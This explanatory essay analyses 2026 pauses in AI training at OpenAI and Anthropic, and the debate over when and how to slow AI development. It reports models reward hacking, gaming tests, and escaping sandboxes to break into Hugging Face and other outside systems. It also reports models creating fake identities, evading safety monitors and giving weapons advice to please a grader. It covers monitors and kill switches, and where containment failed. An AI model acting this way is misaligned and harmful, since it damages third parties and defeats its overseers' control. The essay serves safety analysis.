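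Smaller models are less informative about behaviour. Anthropic had trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 to be misaligned and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a model with consistent or well-hidden bad goals. It had limited confidence that this would hold for Mythos Preview, which was much more capable. The fault in GPT-6.1 Astra may have arisen after pre-training, since OpenAI kept the base model and planned to correct the behaviour with more RL. If so, a forecast based on pre-training would have missed it.

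Small runs are more useful for deciding how to prepare for a large model than for concluding that it will be safe. A developer can secure its systems for the worst plausible forecast, train in stages, and test the model after each stage before continuing. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026, when it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and delayed certain larger RL runs until it had set higher security requirements for them.

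## What happened when labs paused in 2026?

In August, OpenAI delayed its larger reinforcement learning runs, one of several halts in 2026. Anthropic had taken smaller steps in February, before any public incident. In July, models under test broke into outside computer systems, and both companies then stopped parts of their training and testing. OpenAI stopped again in September, after a model in training reached the internet.

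### Anthropic's repairs in the spring

In February Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code and its answers, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer, a habit it had picked up from exercises that did. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers to its answers. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model had learned either habit, changed the exercises and resumed training.

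A developer that goes back to a saved copy of a model loses only the training done since the copy was saved, so it loses little if it notices a fault early. Anthropic did not detect reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

By spring Anthropic was producing RL environments (the exercises in which a model practises and earns rewards) faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case, and faults appeared faster than the company could fix them. Anthropic also found that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Developers try to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would make the model much harder to monitor.

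In April Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. It flagged over 10% of the environments then in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reinstated each one only after it was fixed. Under the new process, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

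Also in April, Anthropic decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers left pre-training and RL to work on security and safeguards, alongside the roughly 150 reassigned product engineers. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. The effort strengthened Anthropic's own systems, but the company largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

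OpenAI had a smaller pause before July. When its long-running model kept working around restrictions during internal use, OpenAI withdrew it from staff, built new tests from the failures, retrained it and restored access under monitoring. One fault was that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks, which OpenAI found training could correct. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator at OpenAI, took it as a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular model even though this somewhat hampered its own research. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, was less reassured. He thinks gradual deployment can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that a company is "sitting on a time bomb" if it keeps patching individual faults.

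### The July incidents

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. Many copies of each model, called agents, worked on separate tasks, and most were not allowed to communicate with one another or use the internet. Some found ways to do both. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one internal team saw signs of this in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its full extent. They repaired the affected system, and OpenAI resumed its cyberattack tests.

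The agents had regained internet access by 8 July. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's security alerts did not lead it to the agents until 19 July, and it connected their activity to the breach the next day.

The test itself contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the answer they needed by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the grader would require more, so they kept attacking for days without improving their scores. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to join in.

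Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, not malicious goals of the model's own. Redwood Research, a safety group that investigated the incident with METR, likewise described agents trying to get a high score. That is somewhat reassuring about the models' motives, but the behaviour could recur wherever a model is strongly driven to pass a test and able to cheat.

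OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left an internet connection open, although the models had been told the environment was simulated and offline. In one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models were reckless in pursuing a narrow goal and may have explained away evidence that the systems were real.

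The British government's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. It had given Mythos 5 internet access for a cyber test, and the model took a series of actions that nobody had authorised. The institute counted 19 such actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Most involved Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Better isolation would not have prevented this incident, because the evaluators had chosen to let the model online.

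More cases emerged later. In September outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). In June an OpenAI agent had also bypassed restrictions on an Australian government statistics site, but the authorities did not hear of it until September. By late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

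### What stopped over the summer

OpenAI's first halt applied to inference, which means running a model rather than training it. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. It also quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible for the incident.

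OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Many of the Astra jobs it had stopped on security grounds were also still on hold on 18 August. The company moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products continued. She called the pause the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development over safety. It was the first such pause in training, but the company had already withdrawn the long-running model from its staff.

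Anthropic paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also stopped using its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. By the time it announced these pauses on 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most RL had resumed. Some environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better monitor.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks". Anthropic described a narrower pause, which halted only the riskier exercises within reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* made the same distinction and reported that Anthropic had earlier seen no immediate need to pause.

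The table covers the main halts from July onwards, including the one OpenAI made in September.

| Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier models running code or internet tools in research clusters | From July, restored case by case |
| OpenAI | RL on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Still on hold on 26 August |
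| OpenAI | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | From 7 August, restored case by case |
| Anthropic | Cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Briefly for internal tests, longer for partners' tests |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October |

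Both companies used the time to add safeguards. Anthropic built a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic adapted the version used in reinforcement learning (RL) so that models would not learn to evade it. OpenAI extended its monitors to all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

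### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model was practising how to find information in a stored copy of the web. It was not supposed to have live internet access, but it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help with its question.

The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI blamed confusion over whether the run should have stopped. If the company's 30-minute rule for serious alerts covered this one, the run lasted about two hours too long.

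Detection was still much faster than in July, when OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were back online, but the company's ability to act on alerts had improved far less.

OpenAI's safety case for this kind of training assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring caught it. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company's decision to halt all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested its defences further.

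This pause was broader than the one in August, which covered only RL on models meant for release. OpenAI counts it as lasting 11 days, from the incident to 1 October. But OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first and announced the wider halt around 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for less than a week.

OpenAI also abandoned the model involved and planned a new training run with better alignment methods. The reward system had correctly penalised the model's behaviour, so a faulty reward could not explain it. In July, by contrast, OpenAI had found that earlier training rewarded some of the cheating that preceded the break-in.

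Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the September announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed several other incidents involving US government websites. In one, agents reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The company found no sign that agents had disclosed nonpublic information in these incidents. It said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

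### Flaws in training and testing

The strongest evidence about the causes comes from Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed RL environments. These were real exercises that models had cheated on during earlier training, or that reviewers had found to be open to cheating. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on them, then placed it in simulations that borrowed details from the OpenAI and AI Security Institute incidents. Another language model simulated the outside world, so the trained model could do no real damage.

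Besides attacking simulated systems, the model tampered with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Before this training, the model did not misbehave as much in the cybersecurity simulations. This comparison is especially useful because the extra training is the main difference between the two versions.

The experiment shows that learning to cheat on ordinary exercises can lead a model to attempt much more harmful things, but not how much cheating it takes. All 80 environments were exploitable, whereas Anthropic's April review flagged just over a tenth of the company's normal mix of environments, some only because the tasks were broken. The tests were also simulations, and the model may have detected this. Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the sole cause of its incidents.

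OpenAI's findings were similar. It examined a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack and found that complex cheating had become more common as training went on, and that training had reinforced it. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages, a habit OpenAI thinks began with exercises that taught them to work together. The two companies therefore blamed similar flaws in different models, although each was investigating itself. METR and Redwood's separate report on the Hugging Face incident makes OpenAI's account easier to trust.

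Conditions during testing also mattered. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers use. Evaluators remove such protections, so a cyber test may be among the most dangerous things a lab does with a model. Yet OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the July tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

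Anthropic's fixes for testing are fairly simple. It now asks partners to seal the test environment and verify the seal before each evaluation, to let the model try to escape under close supervision first, and to check that every task has a solution. Prompts should tell a model what it may not do, rather than make claims about its surroundings that could be false. If the partner's prompt in July had told the models to stay off the internet, the open connection might have led to less harm.

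### Flaws in the defences

OpenAI spent much of its September pause on red-teaming, using teams of AI agents to attack its own defences and find the weak points. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had reduced the number of services through which a model might reach the internet, but had kept a few for routine purposes. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying the agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services".

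OpenAI had therefore resumed training in August behind defences that its own models could break. The August pause had also included red-teaming, but OpenAI did not find or fix all these weaknesses then. A pause of fixed length can end before anyone has found the most serious flaw, and nobody inside the lab can tell how many flaws remain.

The September results were partly encouraging. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Some of the flaws it did find were in other people's software, including the widely used compression tool Brotli, so the fixes also protected outsiders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood had found further weaknesses in a pilot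 review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two reviewers it had since patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

When OpenAI restarted, it cut frontier training off from the live internet and used stored web pages and simulated sites instead. Anthropic had also begun to restrict internet access for its newest models, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access*. Cutting off access removes many routes to outside systems, but it may also give models less practice at handling the real internet safely, which they will have to do once customers use them.

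The failed shutdown led to a separate fix called Control Room. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes it as a central system that a model's software must check before producing more output. A job can run for at most 35 seconds after someone orders it to stop, even if the job itself doesn't respond to the order. A person or another system still has to decide to stop it, and that decision was part of the problem in September.

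### What the pauses cost

OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate excludes staff time and whatever the company lost by training its models later. Anthropic has not said what its delays cost either.

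Customers may not have noticed much. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after it first restricted work on the model.

Monitoring continues after a pause ends, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the inference it covers, although OpenAI notes that this varies considerably from one job to another. A lab with a fixed number of chips could then do only about 83% as much of that work as before (1 divided by 1.2), which over a year is equivalent to losing about two months. If this inference were the main limit on research, permanent monitoring would slow a lab more than OpenAI's two pauses combined.

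In practice the effect is probably smaller. The 20% does not apply to pre-training or to the computing that updates a model's weights during RL, and a lab can buy more chips. Monitoring also prevents some losses from incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which disrupted OpenAI's work for weeks. A company could still cut back on monitoring to save money after a period without incidents. OpenAI has so far expanded its monitoring instead. By November it was monitoring frontier models in all internal deployments that used tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

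### Stopping after an unexplained incident

The events of early July are the best argument for halting work after an unexplained incident. OpenAI had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, and then an outage that the same agents had caused. It repaired the damage and restarted the tests before it understood why the system had failed. If it had waited until it did, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened, at least not that month.

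Being willing to stop would not have been enough to follow the rule, because the team that responded in July had not seen the first signs in May and did not know how the two were connected. The outage may have looked to them like an ordinary fault. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must report a concern and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

It is harder to decide how much a company must explain before it resumes work. Engineers can often establish within days how a model got out, but may need months to learn why it tried. When Anthropic announced on 31 August that most of its work had resumed, it still did not know how far its models had realised that they were on the real internet, or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs. OpenAI closed the gap in its defences after the September incident, but has not said why the model kept looking for a way out when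 its training discouraged this. A strict version of the rule, which required companies to answer such questions first, would have made both wait longer.

Both labs instead resumed once they thought they could contain the behaviour. Resuming is reasonable if containment holds, because researchers need to run models to study them. But OpenAI's containment failed again within weeks of the August restart. The case for waiting for a fuller explanation therefore grows stronger as models get better at breaking out.

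A lab that runs thousands of tests will see strange behaviour in many of them, so stopping everything each time would be unworkable. OpenAI pauses a single activity after a serious alert, which avoids most of this disruption. The September halt was a reasonable next step because the gap might have affected other runs that relied on the same restrictions.

### Were the pauses ad hoc?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's changes of pace "a good first step". But he wanted predictable pacing that outsiders could verify rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

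He was largely right about the summer. Neither company had published a rule that called for two weeks without RL, or for several weeks without certain RL environments. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, which makes it harder to say what would trigger another such pause. The main exception is the set of restrictions on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework called for them.

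Anthropic's halt was even harder to follow from outside. In mid-August, Axios reported, the company maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Some of its own training environments were probably already on hold by then, since it had resumed most RL by the end of the month after a halt of several weeks. The halt was limited, so it didn't strictly contradict the statement, but outsiders who relied on the statement would have had the wrong impression.

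Some improvisation was unavoidable because nobody had written a rule for agents that set up their own message board. Managers could choose which work to stop, so they kept safety research going. But the same managers also decide how serious the incident is, and stopping work hurts their company.

OpenAI's September pause, which came after Adler's comments, addresses part of his criticism. The company announced the pause while it was under way, linked it to a failed assumption in a written safety case, and named the repairs and tests it would complete before resuming training. It has also added preventive controls, including training without live internet access. But OpenAI itself judged whether it had met its conditions for resuming, and it published its fuller account of the repairs on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed.

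## Is it better to slow down early or late?

OpenAI's two pauses in training in 2026 lasted 25 days in total. A slowdown that gave safety research time to catch up would have to last months or years, and companies and governments may not accept more than one. Supporters of pausing therefore disagree about whether to slow down now or wait until AI is close to being able to cause a catastrophe.

### Saving the delay for later

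Safety researchers learn more from strong models than from weak ones. In 2023 researchers could not study how AI agents come to break into another company's systems during a test, because no model could do it.

Strong models can also do some of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the stronger model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

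Political support for a pause may also run out. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) worries that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Ignored warnings can have the same effect if no catastrophe follows.

In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer turned this reasoning into advice for a cautious developer. He suggests that the developer scale up aggressively until AI meaningfully speeds up its own software research. Until then, it should spend most of its safety resources on preparation: warning others about the risks, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and building extremely strong security.

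A company that follows this advice brings the dangerous stage closer for everyone, including its less careful rivals. It also has to finish preparing in time, and OpenAI strengthened much of its containment only after its models had broken into Hugging Face.

### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People have 40 years left to live on average. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine will keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

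If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below 97% (1 minus 40/1,400). If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The choice becomes more interesting if safety research can reduce the risk during a delay. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), *m*₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* the speed at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a share *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). Bostrom's formula then implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

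*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come when research progresses at a moderate pace. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small.

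Under the model, a 19% chance of killing everyone would be acceptable if research reduced the risk by only 10% a year, partly because the potential benefit is so large and future generations are not counted. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not imply any particular policy.

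A simplification also biases the model toward launching early. Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year. The real rate today is about 0.75%, because most people are far from old age. With that rate, the 19% in the table falls to about 6%. A developer facing a 15% risk would then do better to wait, whereas under Bostrom's assumption it would do better to launch at once. The difference shrinks over longer waits, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

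Bostrom then lets the speed of safety progress vary. Before a superintelligent system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they can study the system itself, he expects a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% after that. A risk that began at 20% would fall to 14% in under four months and to 10.5% a year later. Another year at the 5% rate would remove only half a percentage point.

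Bostrom calculates that if the system were available today, the best pause would last 1.3 years for a starting risk of 20% and under four months for a starting risk of 5%. If people can also choose how fast to develop the system, he finds that the best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause.

This advice depends heavily on the assumption that the windfall will occur. The events of 2026 give that assumption some support, since OpenAI could discover GPT-6.1 Astra's deceptive behaviour only by testing the model itself. But after seven more weeks of work, OpenAI had only brought the model's behaviour back to roughly its earlier level.

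The last version of the model adds safety tests. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. The best policy then depends on the results, with an earlier launch after repeated passes and a longer wait after failures. Testing lengthened the average wait in four of Bostrom's eight scenarios and shortened it in the other four. This favours a conditional pause over a fixed one, provided that the people in charge act on the test results.

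### Slowing down early

Anyone who saves the delay for later has to recognise the right moment. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, recommends aggressive pacing from roughly "Automated Coder", the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. The group members' median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030. They warn that by the time everyone agrees it has been reached, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

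Disagreement over whether a milestone has been reached does more harm as research speeds up. If a government needs six months to establish that one has been reached, AI research makes six months of progress in that time at today's pace, but the equivalent of two and a half years if AI has made research five times faster.

Stopping also takes practice. In September, during a fairly harmless incident, OpenAI discovered that it was slow to shut down a run after an alert, and it then built a better way to stop runs. If it had first tried to stop a run in a crisis, it would have discovered the problem during that crisis.

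By that stage, stopping may be much harder. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automating AI research could weaken human oversight and make accidents harder to identify. AI agents might sabotage safety work or set up an unauthorised copy of a model inside the company. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so engineers trying to stop a misbehaving model might have to rely on software that it or its predecessors wrote.

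In 2023, *Planned Obsolescence*, the blog of Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, favoured slowing down immediately and slowing down more later. It considered the most important time to pause to be just before training a model powerful enough to make humans obsolete. It also acknowledged that caution has drawbacks, since AI that could do scientists' work might cure diseases much sooner.

The need for practice supports short, minimally disruptive pauses now, but it does not justify a long one. The worry about missing the danger point is a better reason for a long early slowdown, though such a slowdown adds most of its time before AI becomes very dangerous. Some members of the AI Futures Project think aggressive pacing would clearly be good already, while others consider it neutral or only weakly good. They all support starting a moderate version immediately. For example, companies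 could set aside 5–20% of their compute for safety research and publish the results.

### Capability overhang

An early halt could also cause capabilities to jump when it ends. During the halt, factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, and a developer might then put all of this into its next model. This stored-up progress is called a capability overhang. A jump could be more dangerous than steady growth to the same level, because safety researchers and the public would get no experience with the models in between.

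Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose the largest training run uses 100 units when governments ban larger ones for a year, without restricting chip production. Without the ban, developers would have reached 500 units by the end of the year, training several models of intermediate size along the way. After the ban, they could go from 100 to 500 units in one step.

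Governments can avoid this by lifting the limit gradually. The table shows the largest run that developers could carry out under different arrangements, with the ban ending at month 12.

| Month | No ban | Ban, then no limit | Ban, then a limit that doubles every three months | Ban, then a limit that rises fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
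| 18 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 400 | 220 |
| 24 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 1,600 | 500 |
| 30 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 5,600 | 1,100 |

If the limit doubles every three months, developers catch up about 17 months after the ban ends, and they can test a model at each step before building the next. If the limit rises only fivefold a year, they stay a year behind and the overhang never shrinks, so a court that struck down the limit in month 30 would still allow a fivefold jump.

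The real jump in compute might be smaller. According to Epoch AI, part of the growth comes from longer training runs, whose length has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Unlike chips, training time does not accumulate during a ban, and without this part of the growth the jump would be about 3.6-fold. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the jump would be roughly 2.5-fold if the largest run kept the same length and the same share of the world's chips.

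Better methods increase the effect of added compute. At the rate Carlsmith cites, a year of research makes each unit of compute about 2.8 times as effective, so a fivefold increase in compute would have the effect of a 14-fold increase. A single training run could exceed the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy unless the developer stopped partway through to test.

These figures are for a whole year. Available compute would grow by only about 6% during a two-week halt, so overhang is not a serious objection to pauses like those of 2026.

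Even after a long halt, developers might not catch up at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) points out that progress would jump only if the restriction ended suddenly and developers could make up the lost ground quickly. A very large training run goes better if the developer has already done a somewhat smaller one. A halt may also reduce the income and investment that pay for larger runs.

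In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger (2023) looked for similar jumps in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest case he found was the land speed record. The Second World War interrupted record attempts in 1939, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. After a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, the record rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to its earlier trend.

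Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one than at a faster one. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and skilled staff move elsewhere, and makers of the main input, which for AI is chips, lose an important customer. But few technologies have gone through a temporary ban, so the lack of examples of faster progress afterward is fairly weak evidence. Chip makers might also lose little business if AI companies kept buying chips to run their existing models.

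Overhang is a bigger problem for long international halts. The AI Futures Project calls the computing power left unused during a halt "dry tinder" that could fuel very fast progress if an agreement collapsed. It has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for this reason, but thinks this is less necessary for a slowdown within one country.

### When AI does the research

Many people now propose slowing down when AI research becomes automated. If AI systems can build better ones, progress may become much faster while people understand less of it. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces this idea, recursive self-improvement, to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an advanced enough machine could improve its own design and quickly surpass human intelligence.

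On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published evidence that its research was moving in this direction. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a few percent in early 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

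Claude is especially good at experiments with a fixed goal. In one test, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Choosing what to investigate is harder. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore correct some human mistakes, but it does not yet have the judgement of a good researcher.

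The work that people still do limits how much AI can speed up research, a constraint computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose AI does 80% of the research 50 times faster and people do the rest at their old pace. Research overall is then only 4.6 times faster (1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50)). If AI's share rises to 95%, the overall speedup is about 14 times, and at 99% about 34 times. Most of the acceleration would come as AI took over the last few tasks, so a company might seem only moderately faster until shortly before it became much faster. That favours setting the trigger for slowing down well before full automation.

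Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, but did not say where to set it. Scientific American reported that the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. Anthropic said it would expect to do so itself if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) went further and described the company as urging an industrywide pause.

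Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for its stock market listing days before the warning, and that some observers saw the warning as a way to support its valuation. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing" in the piece but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". The warning may still be true, but investors' interest in it is a reason to want independent evidence, because most of Anthropic's figures come from its own records and some rely on Claude as the judge.

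Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the argument in an August 2026 essay on the blog *Noahpinion*. They think AI will keep taking over research tasks but are unsure how much this will speed up progress. Computing power could become the main limit, or further research could bring smaller returns. Skills that models learn in fields with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not transfer to messier work. They also note that Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities showed no recent speedup.

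That was still true in November. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Over the same period, Claude went from writing very little of Anthropic's code to writing most of it. The steady rise is hard to reconcile with a large acceleration so far, although the index may miss some of the skills that matter most for research.

Fist and Khan nevertheless want the US government to prepare now. They fear that in a crisis politicians would turn to crude measures, such as a ban on new data centres. They propose identifying the riskiest kinds of automated research in advance and setting thresholds for them. If AI reached a threshold, companies would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research and wider use of existing AI. People who doubt that progress will accelerate could accept such a threshold, since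 they do not expect AI to reach it.

### Rules that slow research later

The AI Futures Project has proposed several ways for the US government to slow automated research:

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their compute to serve customers | They could store up training data, and staff could still make models more efficient |
| Fixed shares of compute | Use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows progress most at an early stage |
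| Older models only | Use only AI that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the risk of catastrophe below a level that outside assessors check | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

The publication requirement is meant to discourage companies from secretly using the safety share to make their models more capable, because they would have to give the results to their competitors. But researchers might then avoid experimenting on their company's best methods, which would make their work less useful. The group therefore suggests starting the share at about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

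The group considers a risk limit the best option if assessors can do it well, because companies could go faster when they had good evidence of safety. Its example is a limit of about 1% a month for each company, which it calls "enormously high". If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. The group is highly uncertain about the real figures, but in its example the assessors estimate a 75% risk of an AI takeover if companies go at full speed.

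Restricting research to older models has a different advantage, because the rule becomes stricter as the danger grows. A company loses little when AI contributes little to research or improves slowly, since a nine-month-old model is then almost as useful as a new one. The same rule causes a long delay once AI does most of the research and improves quickly. Governments could therefore introduce it early without using up most of the delay before it was needed, and people who doubt that AI will speed up research would have less reason to object.

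Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. If the model had just finished training, a nine-month rule would have kept it out of AI research until late November. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model helps build its successor would have ended between late April and late May.

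## Should a lab pause if its rivals do not?

A company that kept its best model out of AI research for nine months would lose ground to any rival that did not. The most common objection to pausing is that if the most careful developer stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead and build the dangerous system first.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Whether the labs are in this position depends on how their risks compare, how far ahead the leader is, and how rivals would respond to a pause.

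### Two labs in a race

Suppose a careful lab is three months ahead of its rival in building a system that could cause a catastrophe. If the careful lab builds it first, the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and six more months of safety work would reduce this to 6%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 20%. Suppose also that only the first system matters, because whoever has it can protect the world against later ones.

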